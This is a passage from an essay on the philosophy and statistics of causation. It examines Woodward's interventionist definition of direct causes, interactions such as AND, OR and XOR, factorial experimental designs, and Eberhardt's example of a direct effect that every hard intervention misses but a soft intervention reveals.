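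Baumgartner thinks Woodward meant "and" in 2003, but by 2008 Woodward seemed to treat causal claims that require impossible interventions as ill-defined rather than false. On either view, a context that nobody could create even in principle cannot make x a direct cause.

### AND, OR and XOR

Three simple rules show how much the choice of context matters. Let x, w and z each be 0 or 1, and let q be the probability that w = 1. Suppose for now that x does not affect w. Under AND, z = 1 only if x and w are both 1, as with the petrol and the battery. Under OR, z = 1 if at least one is 1. Under XOR (exclusive or), z = 1 if exactly one is 1.

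| Rule | Effect of x with w clamped at 0 | Effect of x with w clamped at 1 | Average effect of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | q |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 − q |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2q |

The average weights the two clamped effects by how often each value of w occurs. For XOR, this gives (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

Suppose that x needs ten other conditions instead of one. Only one of the 1,024 clamped settings, the one with every condition present, will show an effect. An experimenter who tried the settings in random order would need about 512 attempts on average to find it. But if each condition naturally holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all ten hold at once is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An ordinary randomised trial that left the conditions alone would show an average effect of about 0.35, which is easy to detect.

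OR describes backup causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either of two gene complexes can produce a trait. The second is normally inactive but switches on if the first fails, so disabling the first makes no difference to the trait. A geneticist can reveal the first complex's effect by keeping the second inactive while varying the first. She can then disable the first and vary the second. In general, to see what x does, an experimenter must switch w off if it is a backup and on if it is a requirement. If she doesn't know which it is, she has to try both values.

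The genes also show how an interaction can hide inside a total effect of zero. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, describes a way of splitting a total effect that he credits to Tyler VanderWeele. Suppose the first complex starts out disabled, so the backup is active, and we switch the first complex on:

- Direct effect, with the backup still active: 0, because the trait is already present.
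- Indirect effect, from the backup switching off while the first complex stays disabled: −1.
- Interaction, which is the direct effect with the backup inactive minus the direct effect with it active: 1 − 0 = 1.

The sum is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. (The paper prints the interaction term with the opposite sign, but then the three terms don't add up to the total effect.)

XOR describes a staircase light with a switch at each end. Flipping the bottom switch always changes the light, but whether "up" means on or off depends on the top switch. Clamping the top switch in either position reveals the full effect of the bottom one. But if the top switch is up exactly half the time, moving the bottom switch from down to up has an average effect of zero. If the top switch is up 45% of the time (q = 0.45), the average effect is 0.1, and an experimenter who ignored the top switch would need roughly 400 trials in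 each group for a good chance of detecting it. With the top switch clamped, two trials would be enough, but she can't clamp it if she can't observe it.

A single clamp and an average therefore fail in different cases. When an effect has ten requirements, almost every clamp hides it, but the average may be substantial. When the staircase has ten extra switches that each always flip the light, the effect is full at all 1,024 settings. Yet if each extra switch is up 10% of the time, independently of the rest, the average effect is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A single extra switch that is up half of the time reduces the average to zero.

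Two of Woodward's statements about total causes also conflict in the XOR case. He first writes that x is a total cause of z if an intervention on x alone would change z for some values of the other variables. The bottom switch meets this condition. He then gives two principles meant to express the same idea, but they require x and z to be correlated when someone intervenes on x. At q = 0.5 the switch and the light are uncorrelated, so the principles imply that the switch is not a total cause.

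We can avoid the conflict by defining effects relative to background circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends for nonlinear systems. The bottom switch then has an effect of 1 when the top switch is down and −1 when it is up.

### Varying everything at once

Science students often learn to change only one factor at a time. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) calls this a dogma that the statistician Ronald Fisher proved "decisively wrong". A *factorial design* instead varies all the factors together. A full factorial design includes every combination of their values.

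Fisher developed these designs for agriculture, and the Rothamsted research station in England used them extensively. Fisher (1937) devoted a chapter of *The Design of Experiments* to them. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), he thought their most important advantage was that a conclusion has "a wider inductive basis" when the experimenter varies the other ingredients than when she keeps them constant. He also thought that anyone modifying a complicated machine should always expect the modifications to interact.

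An attempt to replicate a drug study may give the opposite result if the second laboratory clamps the temperature at a different value, and both results may be correct. A factorial experiment that includes both temperatures would show why the results differ.

Still, "decisively wrong" seems too strong. Someone who starts with a working car and removes one requirement at a time will find every requirement, because the engine will fail each time. With x and ten other conditions, this takes eleven trials, while a full factorial design takes 2,048. Changing one thing at a time fails if she starts with everything missing, because no single addition will start the car. For OR, where any one condition is enough, the method works when she starts with everything missing and fails when she starts with everything present.

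Factorial designs use subjects efficiently. Suppose a trial of two treatments assigns 100 people to each of the four combinations. All 400 people contribute to the estimate for each treatment, because 200 received it and 200 did not. A design with one untreated group and one group for each treatment would need 600 people to make both comparisons with 200 people per group.

The usual summary of a factorial experiment is the *main effect*. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) defines it for factors with two levels as an average that gives every setting of the other factors equal weight. With two factors, the main effect of x is

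½ [(z₁₁ − z₀₁) + (z₁₀ − z₀₀)]

where z₁₀ is the average outcome with x = 1 and w = 0, and so on. For AND this gives ½. With ten required conditions it gives 1/1,024, or about 0.001, even if all ten conditions are common in the real world. For XOR it is always zero, because equal weights amount to q = 0.5.

A balanced factorial experiment therefore provides the data needed to detect XOR, but a researcher who looks only at the main effects will miss it. The effect appears in the *interaction*, which is the difference between the two bracketed terms. The interaction is 1 for AND and −2 for XOR. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, credits Fisher with developing the idea of interaction and argues that it leads to the principle of *marginality*, which is roughly that researchers should not interpret a main effect until they have considered the interactions involving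 that factor.

Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. VSNi's *The rule of three* recounts that Jerzy Neyman raised this objection in 1935, when Frank Yates presented a paper on factorial designs to the Royal Statistical Society. Suppose the outcome in the trial with 400 people has a standard deviation of 1. The main effect compares two groups of 200, so its standard error is 0.1. The interaction combines four groups of 100, so its standard error is 0.2. To estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect, the researcher would need four times as many people.

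The number of combinations is another problem, since it doubles with every factor that has two levels. *Fractional* designs test only some of the combinations, as *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) explains. This can make an interaction look like a main effect. Suppose a researcher has three factors and tests only these four of the eight combinations:

| x | w | v | z = w XOR v |
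|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome seems to depend entirely on x, although x has no effect on it. In this design, x is independent of w and of v separately, but w and v together determine x. The interventions therefore don't meet Woodward's definition, which requires them to be independent of one another.

An experimenter who suspects that x has an effect only when many conditions hold can also randomise those conditions with unequal probabilities, which keeps every combination possible. If she randomises ten conditions with fair coins, about one subject in 1,024 will have them all, whereas if she includes each condition with probability 0.9, about 35% will. The conditions are still independent of x and of each other, so she can still draw the same causal conclusions, although rare combinations will have few subjects.

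### Four designs compared

Clamping and factorial randomisation both isolate the direct route from x to z. Clamping gives the effect in one context that the experimenter chooses, while a factorial design covers many contexts in proportions she chooses.

A soft intervention on x alone lets the other variables vary as they usually do, including in response to x. It therefore measures a total effect in contexts that actually occur. In the example of the two gene complexes, partly suppressing the first would let the backup compensate, and the trait might not change.

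Even when x doesn't affect the other variables, a soft intervention doesn't weight all contexts equally, because it may move x more in some of them. Suppose half of all car owners are careful and half are careless, and that a garage fills half of the empty tanks, chosen at random:

| Owners | Battery charged | Tank full before | Tank full after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Careless | 50% | 40% | 70% |

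Within each group, the state of the tank is independent of the state of the battery. The intervention is soft because the owner's habits still influence whether the tank is full. Averaged over both groups, the share of full tanks rises by 17.5 percentage points and the share of cars that start rises by about 9.9 points, or about 0.56 extra starts per extra full tank. Randomising petrol across all cars would show an effect of 0.725, because 72.5% of batteries are charged. The soft intervention gives a lower figure because it mostly fills the tanks of careless owners, whose batteries are often dead.

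Soft interventions on several variables at once can change how often each context occurs. Raising the frequency of each of ten requirements from 90% to 95% increases the average effect of x from 0.35 to about 0.60. In the XOR case, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the average effect of x from zero to −0.2, so a soft intervention on w can reveal an effect that varying x alone would hide.

The experimenter still has to separate direct from indirect effects statistically, which latent confounders make harder. XOR at q = 0.5 also violates the faithfulness assumption behind Eberhardt and Scheines's single-experiment result, because x and z are independent overall even though changing x always changes z.

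| Design | Contexts sampled | Isolates the direct route? | AND with ten requirements | XOR with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the rest, randomise x | One, chosen by the experimenter | Yes | Effect visible in 1 of 1,024 settings | Full effect at either setting |
| Randomise everything | All combinations, in chosen proportions | Yes | Average of 0.001 with fair coins, 0.35 with 90% probabilities | Main effect zero with a fair coin, but visible in the interaction |
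| Soft intervention on x alone | Those that occur, weighted by how far x moves in each | No | About 0.35 per unit of change in x, if x moves equally in all contexts | Zero, if x moves equally in all contexts |
| Soft interventions on several variables | Those that occur, in shifted proportions | Only with further assumptions | Larger if the requirements become more common | Visible once q moves away from 0.5 |

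The AND column assumes that each requirement naturally holds 90% of the time.

An experimenter who has plenty of control but doesn't know which contexts matter should probably randomise everything and examine the combinations separately. If she has a working system, clamping the other variables at their current values takes less work and will reveal whatever the system currently depends on.

### How interaction depends on the scale

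Whether two causes interact can depend on how we measure effects. Suppose that x and w have these effects on the risk of a disease:

| | Without w | With w |
|---|---|---|
| Without x | 2% | 10% |
| With x | 4% | 20% |

The cause x doubles the risk with or without w, so the two causes do not interact on a multiplicative scale. They interact strongly on an additive scale, because x raises the risk by 2 percentage points without w (from 2% to 4%) and by 10 points with it (from 10% to 20%). If the risk with both causes were 12%, x would add 2 points in each case, so there would be no additive interaction. The causes would still interact on a multiplicative scale, because x would double the risk without w but raise it by only a fifth with w.

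The result is different again on the odds scale, where x and w interact slightly. In the table as it stands, x multiplies the odds of the disease by 2.04 without w and by 2.25 with it. Plečko extends his decompositions to the logarithms of risks and odds, which turn ratios into differences.

The additive scale is usually the right one for deciding whom to help. Removing x from 1,000 people with w would prevent 100 cases of the disease, compared with 20 among 1,000 people without w. The ratio is 2 in both groups, but treating them alike for that reason would be a mistake.

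A change of scale that preserves the order of the outcomes can't remove an interaction in which the effect vanishes or reverses. It can stretch or shrink an effect, but it can't make a zero effect positive or a positive effect negative. If petrol makes no difference when the battery is dead, for example, the difference is zero and the ratio is 1. The interactions in AND, OR and XOR are therefore not artefacts of the scale. The scale also doesn't affect whether x is a direct cause, since Woodward's definition depends only on whether the distribution of z changes.

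Averages are less robust because they can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose a fertiliser raises the yield from 1 tonne to 3 on half of a farmer's fields and lowers it from 10 tonnes to 8 on the other half. The average change in tonnes is zero. On a logarithmic scale the average change is positive, equivalent to multiplying each yield by about 1.55. The farmer is paid by the tonne, so he has no reason to buy the fertiliser for every field, but he should use it on the low-yield ones.

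### Some context, the average, and the contexts that occur

One cause can have several correct effect sizes, as in the car owners' example. With a charged battery, the effect of petrol is 1. A balanced factorial experiment would give an average of 0.5, because it would charge half of the batteries. Among the cars as they are, the average is 0.725. Among those with empty tanks it is 0.56, which is the relevant figure for a garage deciding whether to fill them.

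Plečko's framework shows how these figures relate to what someone would see by just watching the cars. Cars with full tanks start about 81% of the time, and cars with empty tanks never start. This difference of 0.81 is the sum of three terms:

- 0.56 is the effect of petrol among the cars whose tanks are empty.
- 0.25 is the interaction between petrol and whatever makes some tanks fuller than others. Petrol has an effect of 0.81 among the cars that already have it, which is 0.25 more than among those that don't.
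- 0 is the difference that would remain if every tank were empty, since no car would start.

Here the confounder, the owner's carefulness, inflates the apparent effect only because petrol and the battery interact.

It therefore matters whether a researcher is asking if x has an effect in some context, on average, or in the contexts that occur. If the other variables don't respond to x, a non-zero average effect implies an effect in at least one context, but a zero average doesn't rule one out, as XOR shows. An effect in some context may also be irrelevant in practice. If a machine starts only when someone presses a button and turns a key, and the only key has been destroyed, pressing the button won't start it. The button is still a direct cause under Woodward's definition, because pressing it would start the machine if someone made a new key and turned it.

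## A direct cause that holding observed variables fixed cannot reveal

An experimenter can't hold the top switch of the staircase light fixed if she can't observe it. Eberhardt gives a noisy version of this problem. Two variables, s and w, influence r. The probability that r = 1 is 0.8 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0.2 otherwise. The experimenter observes s and r but not w.

Let q be the probability that w = 1. Randomising s then gives

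- P(r = 1 | do(s = 1)) = 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q
- P(r = 1 | do(s = 0)) = 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q = 0.2 + 0.6q

The effect of s is the difference, 0.6 − 1.2q, which is zero only when q = 0.5. At that value r equals 1 half the time whatever s is, and no hard intervention on s or r shows that s matters.

Eberhardt's main example is harder than this one to dismiss as a coincidence of the value 0.5, because in it a soft intervention on another observed variable can reveal an effect that every hard intervention misses.

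### Models T and C

The example compares two models, T (for triangle) and C (for chain). In both, x causes y and y causes z. Both also have an unobserved variable u that causes x and z, and another, v, that causes y and z. The only difference is that in T, x also causes z directly.

The drug trial from the first section fits Eberhardt's abstract variables well. Let x be the drug, y aspirin and z recovery. Let u = 1 for young patients, who get the drug more often and tend to recover even without it. Let v = 1 for patients with a gene that helps them recover and also gives them headaches, for which they take aspirin.

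| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| u = 1 (young) | 0.3 |
| v = 1 (has the gene) | 0.4 |
| x = 1 (gets the drug) | 0.8 if u = 1, otherwise 0.2 |
| y = 1 (takes aspirin) | 0.8 if v = 1 or x = 1, otherwise 0.2 |
| z = 1 (recovers), in C | 0.8 if u, v or y is 1, otherwise 0.2 |
| z = 1 (recovers), in T | As in C, except when u = x = y = 1: then 0.65 if v = 1, and 0.9 if v = 0 |

In T, the drug acts directly only on young patients who take aspirin, harming those with the gene and helping those without it.

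### Why clamping finds nothing

The test for a direct cause randomises the drug and gives everybody aspirin:

| Patients | Share | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug, in T | Contribution to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, with the gene | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.018 |
| Young, without the gene | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.018 |
| Older | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

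The harm of 15 percentage points has a weight of 0.12 and the benefit of 10 points has a weight of 0.18, so they cancel. If the experimenter instead withholds aspirin from everyone, 54.8% of patients recover with or without the drug, in both models. She has therefore found a controlled direct effect of zero at both values of y.

Under Woodward's definition, x is therefore not a direct cause of z in T relative to {x, y, z}, but it is relative to all five variables, because clamping u, v and y at 1 leaves a difference between 0.65 and 0.80. Here, enlarging the set adds a direct cause instead of turning one into an indirect cause, and neither u nor v lies on any path from x to z.

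Other experiments do no better. Eberhardt shows that T and C give exactly the same joint distribution of x, y and z in seven situations:

1. observing without intervening
2. randomising x
3. randomising y
4. randomising z
5. randomising x and y
6. randomising x and z
7. randomising y and z

That is every possibility except randomising all three variables, which would leave nothing to measure. The models have the same probabilities as well as the same pattern of independences, so no statistical method could tell them apart with these data.

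Three of the matches are trivial because T and C differ only in how z responds to its causes, and randomising z overrides that response. In the other four situations, the models differ only for young patients who get both the drug and aspirin. The changes cancel if 40% of those patients have the gene, and 40% always do. Patients on the drug take aspirin 80% of the time whether or not they have the gene, so knowing that a treated patient took aspirin doesn't help predict whether they have the gene. The same is true when the experimenter assigns the aspirin.

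The interventions on x and y remove the confounding from the unobserved common causes u and v by cutting the arrows from u to x and from v to y. This leaves u and v as two independent sources of noise in z. In T this noise determines the direction of the drug's effect, so averaging over the noise, rather than confounding, removes the effect.

Measuring just one hidden variable, v, along with x, y and z would reveal the disputed arrow. With y clamped at 1, the drug changes recovery by −4.5 percentage points among patients with the gene and by +3 points among those without it. Measuring u instead would not help, because the changes cancel even among young patients alone. Eberhardt imagines one team that studies x, y and z and finds no direct effect of x on z, and a second that studies u, x and z and does find one. But the second team would also find one in C, because it leaves out y and so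 counts the route through y as direct.

### How a soft intervention breaks the cancellation

Suppose the experimenter changes only P(y = 1 | v = 1, x = 1) in both models, raising it from 0.8 to 0.85. Treated patients with the gene become slightly more likely to take aspirin, and everyone else behaves as before. This is a soft intervention on y, because the drug and the gene still influence who takes aspirin.

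Among 1,000 young patients on the drug, 400 have the gene and 600 do not. The table shows how many of them take aspirin, and how many recoveries the arrow from x to z adds or removes in T:

| | Aspirin takers with the gene | Aspirin takers without it | Change in recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 320 | 480 | −48 + 48 = 0 |
| After | 340 | 480 | −51 + 48 = −3 |

Taking aspirin is now weak evidence of having the gene, so the share of carriers among these aspirin takers rises from 40% to about 41.5%, and the harm outweighs the benefit. Young patients on the drug make up 24% of the population, so a loss of 3 in 1,000 among them is a loss of 0.00072 overall. Eberhardt reports that P(x = y = z = 1) is 0.24856 in T and 0.24928 in C, and adds that the difference "is not a rounding error".

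The difference is still very small. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who knew the exact prediction of C would need about 2.8 million patients. Looking only at the patients with x = y = 1, of whom 80% recover in C and 79.77% in T, would reduce the total to about 760,000. If she also had to estimate the 80% recovery rate from an untouched control group, she would need about 3 million in all.

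Most of the difficulty arises because the nudge is so small. If she could stop all treated patients with the gene from taking aspirin, the harmful half of the effect would disappear from the group with x = y = 1, and the recovery rate there would be 86.3% in T and 80% in C. About 1,600 patients would then be enough. The intervention would still be soft, because aspirin would still depend on both the drug and the gene.

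Many other soft interventions fail at any sample size:

- **Any soft intervention on x.** It may change how many young patients get the drug, but 40% of them will still have the gene.
- **A soft intervention on y that changes only P(y = 1 | v = 1, x = 0).** It affects only untreated patients, and the two models agree about them.
- **A soft intervention on y that raises the chance of taking aspirin equally for all treated patients.** Aspirin remains uninformative about the gene.

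The last of these follows from Eberhardt's constraints, and it rules out the simplest intervention an experimenter might think of, encouraging everybody to take a little more aspirin. To succeed, she has to affect carriers and non-carriers differently without knowing which patients are which.

This success is consistent with the pair of graphs from Zhou and colleagues, where a hard intervention on y shows whether the arrow x → z exists and a soft one does not. Their graphs are those of C and T without u. Zhou and colleagues compare patterns of independence and invariance, and a soft intervention on y leaves those patterns the same in both graphs, so T and C differ only in their exact probabilities.

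Exact probabilities are useful only to someone who knows what each model predicts, and a different chain could predict the same ones as T. Suppose that the drug has no direct effect, but that 40% of patients carry a second gene, independently of the first. Among young patients on aspirin, treated or not, 65% of those with the second gene recover and 90% of those without it. Aspirin is normally unrelated to the second gene, so 80% of these patients recover overall, and this chain matches T and C in all seven situations. Now suppose the intervention sets the chance that a treated patient takes aspirin at 0.78, plus 0.05 for each of the two genes the patient carries. The probability that x = y = z = 1 is then 0.24856, exactly as in T, and the rest of the distribution also matches T. The soft intervention therefore separates T from C, but it does not prove that the arrow exists unless the researcher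 knows how she has changed the dependence of y on its hidden causes.

### How special the case is

T needs two coincidences. First, v must have no influence on y when x = 1. Second, the direct effects of x must cancel over v within each value of u. If d₁ is the effect when v = 1 and d₀ the effect when v = 0, this means

P(v = 1) × d₁ + P(v = 0) × d₀ = 0

In T, for young patients on aspirin, 0.4 × (−0.15) + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0. The parameters that satisfy exact equations like this one have measure zero, and the same kind of argument shows that violations of faithfulness are rare.

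T violates faithfulness in an unusual way. The passive data satisfy the ordinary form of the assumption, because they show no independence among x, y and z. The violation appears only when the experimenter randomises both x and y, which makes x and z independent even though an arrow joins them. Cancelling paths can't explain this independence, because the interventions leave only the direct path from x to z.

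Eberhardt also contrasts T with the noisy XOR model, which requires P(w = 1) to be exactly 0.5. T can work at any value of P(v = 1) strictly between 0 and 1, provided the other parameters are suitable. This contrast seems weaker than he suggests. If the noisy XOR model is made less symmetrical, so that s has an effect of a when w = 0 and −b when w = 1, the effects cancel on average when q = a/(a + b). With a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, that gives q = 0.4, as in T. Both models therefore require one exact relation among their parameters. The more important difference is that T contains a third observed variable, y, through which a soft intervention can break that relation.

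The case is also easy to construct, which is a stronger reason to take it seriously. For any chain with the structure of C in which v stops influencing y at one value of x, there is a model with the extra arrow that matches the chain in all seven situations. A researcher who has found such a chain and run every hard experiment on its observed variables still can't exclude the arrow without a further assumption. Eberhardt adds that another unobserved variable between x and y would create even more ways to satisfy the constraints.

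Exact cancellation may never happen, but near-cancellation doesn't take much luck, and it can also make the direct effect hard to detect. If 41% of patients had the gene instead of 40%, the drug's direct effect with aspirin clamped at 1 would be −0.00075, and a trial would need about 4.5 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. At 50%, the effect would be −0.0075, and the trial would still need about 45,000 people in each group, even though the drug changes some patients' chances by 15 percentage points.

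Varied soft interventions offer some protection. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (2019) describes a method that repeatedly picks a variable at random and gives it a new, randomly chosen response to its causes. An exact cancellation of paths would be very unlikely to persist through many such changes. The method assumes that there are no latent confounders, but the same reasoning applies to T, because a random new response for y would almost certainly make aspirin depend on the gene among treated patients. An experimenter would again need a large enough sample to detect this dependence.

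### The deterministic version

The hidden effect can be as large as an effect can be. Eberhardt gives versions of T and C in which u and v are fair coins and everything else follows from them with certainty. In both models, x = 1 exactly when u = 0, and y = 1 when v or x is 1. The rules for z are:

- In C, z = 0 when u, v and y are all 1, and z = 1 otherwise.
- In T, z = 1 whenever u or y is 0. When both are 1, z = 1 if x equals v, and z = 0 if it doesn't.

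With u = y = 1 in T, changing x always flips z. The hidden coin v decides which way, as the top switch does on the staircase. When the experimenter clamps y at 1, z equals 1 in 75% of cases whatever value she gives x, and the same is true in C. (Eberhardt states that u and v must both be fair coins for this to work, but the cancellation seems to require it only of v.)

A soft intervention on y alone would not help, because u and x are never both 1 unless somebody intervenes on x. The experimenter would have to randomise x as well. Eberhardt doesn't find the deterministic case very enlightening, because deterministic relations are often harder to discover anyway. He considers the noisy version, in which every combination of values can occur, much stronger evidence of a problem.

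### Experimental indistinguishability

T and C belong to a wider family of models that experiments fail to distinguish. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, compares three models, PM1, PM2 and PM3, with the same variables and hidden causes. PM2 is a chain, while PM1 and PM3 have the extra arrow from x to z. In all three, u and v are fair coins, and x and y depend on their causes as they do in T.

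The three models give identical distributions under passive observation and in every experiment that randomises one variable. They differ in what happens when the experimenter clamps y at 1 and varies x:

| Model | Arrow x → z? | P(z = 1) with x = 0 | P(z = 1) with x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM1 | Yes | 0.7775 | 0.80 |
| PM2 | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PM3 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

PM1 satisfies faithfulness in every experiment, so assuming faithfulness does not rule out its agreement with PM2 on single interventions. The direct effects in PM1 appear when x = 0 and y = 1. They are +0.04 when u and v are both 1, −0.16 when only u is 1, −0.01 when only v is 1, and +0.04 when neither is. If the experimenter randomises only x, y still depends on v, so the four groups defined by u and v reach y = 1 at different rates. Weighted by those rates, the four effects sum to zero. The same happens if she randomises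 only y, because x still depends on u. Randomising both gives the four groups equal weight and reveals an average effect of −0.0225. Eberhardt does not know how common such cases are, and thinks they may be quite rare in practice.

He also proves that hidden confounding makes experiments far more demanding even when faithfulness holds. If every pair of variables may have a hidden common cause, a researcher who relies on independence tests needs N experiments for N variables in the worst case, and one of them must randomise all but one of the variables at once. To learn whether the first variable in a long chain directly affects the last, she has to intervene on every variable in between, because conditioning on them is not enough when there are confounders. For 16 variables, she needs 16 experiments, including one that randomises 15 variables at once, whereas 5 hard experiments are enough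 without confounders.

Stronger assumptions about the equations can replace many of these experiments. In a linear system, x has the same direct effect on z whatever values the hidden variables take, so the effect can't reverse and average out as it does in T. Eberhardt cites results showing that experiments on one variable at a time are enough to identify the causal structure of a linear system, even with hidden confounders and without assuming faithfulness.

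PM3 is the same kind of case as T, and no hard experiment on x, y and z separates it from PM2. It has the same graph as PM1, where clamping y does reveal the arrow. Whether clamping works can therefore depend on probabilities involving variables the experimenter has never observed. In *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) ask which differences between causal structures cannot be detected by any observation of the visible variables or intervention on them. The difference between the graphs of PM2 and PM3 is not one of these, because almost any other choice of parameters would make the extra arrow detectable.

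## Whether the definition of a direct cause should change

Under Woodward's definition, whether the drug in model T is a direct cause of recovery depends on which variables are in the set. It is not a direct cause relative to the drug, aspirin and recovery, but it becomes one when age and the gene are added. Eberhardt doesn't call this inconsistent, since the definition doesn't require the same answer for every set. He objects that a scientist who can run any randomised trial she likes on the three observed variables still can't find an arrow that is really there. He considers several ways to amend the definition or accept it as it is, and thinks each would lose something that made it attractive.

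### Assumptions that would exclude the example

To rule out unobserved common causes, we could apply the definition only to *causally sufficient* sets of variables, which contain every common cause of their members. Woodward may have assumed this restriction, because his book doesn't discuss sets that omit a common cause, as Clark Glymour noted in a review. The drug, aspirin and recovery don't form a causally sufficient set, since age influences both the drug and recovery. But the experiment still fails to detect the arrow when we randomise the drug and clamp the aspirin, even though this removes the confounding and so makes the three variables causally sufficient in the situation that matters.

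We could also require the set to be causally sufficient before anyone intervenes. This would exclude T, but not Eberhardt's smaller example, in which s and w influence r, because w influences only r and so isn't a common cause. To exclude that example, we would have to require scientists to observe every source of noise. Even if we required only causal sufficiency, the definition wouldn't apply to much of science. In econometrics, a latent confounder is often just a name for whatever makes two error terms correlated, so there may be no definite variable to add to the set.

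Requiring faithfulness looks more promising, but only if we require it in every experiment, because T satisfies it in the passive data. But this also excludes cases that the definition handles well, such as deterministic systems and a birth-control pill whose two effects on thrombosis cancel. Interventions are most useful in cases like these, and Woodward uses one to motivate his account.

We could keep only the part of faithfulness that T violates, and assume that whenever an arrow joins x and z, clamping the other observed variables at some value will reveal it. This would not rule out deterministic systems or the pill example. But it assumes that the clamping test never misses an arrow, and T is a counterexample to that.

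A third approach restricts the form of the causal relations, for instance to linear ones. This would exclude T, but it would also exclude interactive causes such as petrol. Woodward included the words "at some value" to cover such causes.

A milder restriction would rule out cases where, with the observed variables clamped, x raises the chance of z for some people and lowers it for others. Effects that all go in the same direction can't average out to zero. Petrol meets this restriction because it never stops a car from starting, but the drug in T violates it. But drugs that help some patients and harm others are not unusual, and we can't tell from an average effect of zero in a trial whether a drug is one of them.

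Researchers can adopt and defend any of these assumptions for a particular study. But if one were part of the definition, the definition would not apply wherever that assumption failed, even when researchers had already found the cause by experiment.

### Accepting that the drug is not a direct cause

We could also keep the definition and accept that, for anyone working with the three observed variables, the drug is not a direct cause of recovery, because no hard intervention would show it to be one. We already have to say something similar when two routes from x to z cancel and nobody observes y. Woodward meant his account to serve people who want to change things, and they can reasonably ignore an arrow that makes no difference to anything they could do.

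But the arrow does affect the result of an experiment they could do. A soft intervention on aspirin separates T from C, and the scientist still observes the same three variables. Eberhardt remarks that a "nifty scientist" could then demonstrate a direct effect that supposedly doesn't exist.

Defenders of the definition can reply, fairly convincingly, that the scientist is in effect reasoning with a larger set, and that the drug is a direct cause relative to that set. A chain with a second gene could produce the same numbers, so she has to know how her intervention changed aspirin's dependence on its hidden causes, which lie outside the original set.

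The patients might still object, because the drug harms a young carrier on aspirin whether or not anyone has recorded her age and genes. We could define direct causes for each individual, and the drug would then be a direct cause of her recovery even relative to the three variables. But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the definition would lose its close connection to experiments.

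It wouldn't deal with every version of T either, because we can read the probabilities as chances that belong to each individual, as Eberhardt points out. For example, v could be a passing state of the body, rather than a gene, and every patient could be in that state 40% of the time. The harm and the benefit would then average out within each young patient on aspirin, whose chance of recovery would be 80% with or without the drug.

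### Causes relative to a set of variables

Critics had attacked the definition's relativity before Eberhardt published his example. In *Interventionism Defended*, McCain (2015) recounts an exchange about this relativity between the philosopher Michael Strevens and Woodward. They discussed *contributing causes*, which include indirect causes. Roughly, x is a contributing cause of z if a chain of direct causes leads from x to z and some intervention on x changes z while the variables off that chain stay fixed.

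This definition also refers to a set of variables, so Strevens objected in 2007 that it would make the facts about causation depend on the perspective of whoever chose the variables. Woodward replied in 2008 that x is a contributing cause of z, without qualification, if it is one relative to at least one set of variables.

That reply works only if adding variables to a set never removes a cause. Strevens argued that it can. In his example, an experimenter studying bottled water and heart disease gets people to drink more water by feeding them salty food, which itself promotes heart disease. He argued that the salt counts as a proper intervention on water as long as the set leaves out hardening of the arteries, so water counts as a cause of heart disease. Adding that variable reveals the salt's separate route to heart disease, and water no longer counts as a cause.

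McCain answers that salt never counted as an intervention on water. If we locked the subjects in a room with a fixed amount of water and varied the salt in their food, their rate of heart disease would change. Salt is therefore a direct cause of heart disease relative to salt, water and heart disease alone, which disqualifies it as an intervention on water without any mention of arteries.

This seems right about the example, but McCain also argues that no example of this kind could succeed, partly because a variable that isn't a direct cause relative to a small set can't become one when the set grows. T is a counterexample to that step, since the drug becomes a direct cause when age and the gene are added to the set. But T only shows that a direct cause can appear, and Strevens needs a case in which one disappears, so McCain's conclusion may still be true.

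Woodward accepts that his reply doesn't extend to direct causes. In the chain x → y → z, x is a direct cause of z relative to {x, z}. If being a direct cause relative to one set made x a direct cause without qualification, the graph of all three variables would need an arrow from x to z, which would wrongly predict that x can change z while y is clamped. So showing that the drug is a direct cause relative to *some* set doesn't settle the case of T.

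Relativity is also arguably a virtue, even for contributing causes. Suppose that x affects z by two routes that cancel, and that nobody has thought of y. On Woodward's 2008 account, x is a cause of z because a set that includes y exists. Someone could correctly believe that x causes z and still not know what to hold fixed in order to change z by changing x. If causes are relative to a set, x isn't a cause of z until y is in the set, so anyone who knows that x causes z also knows which variables to control. Relativity therefore fits Woodward's slogan, "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations", better than his reply to Strevens does.

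An intervention also has to come from outside the system, so the investigator has to decide where the system ends before asking what an intervention would do. This decision depends on the investigator's interests. But two investigators who choose the same variables should agree about the causes whatever their interests, just as two people who choose the same pair of cities should agree about the distance between them.

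However, the slogan doesn't clearly support what the definition implies about T. If soft interventions count as manipulations, T and C differ in their manipulability relations relative to the same three variables, so the slogan allows a causal difference between them.

### Admitting soft interventions into the definition

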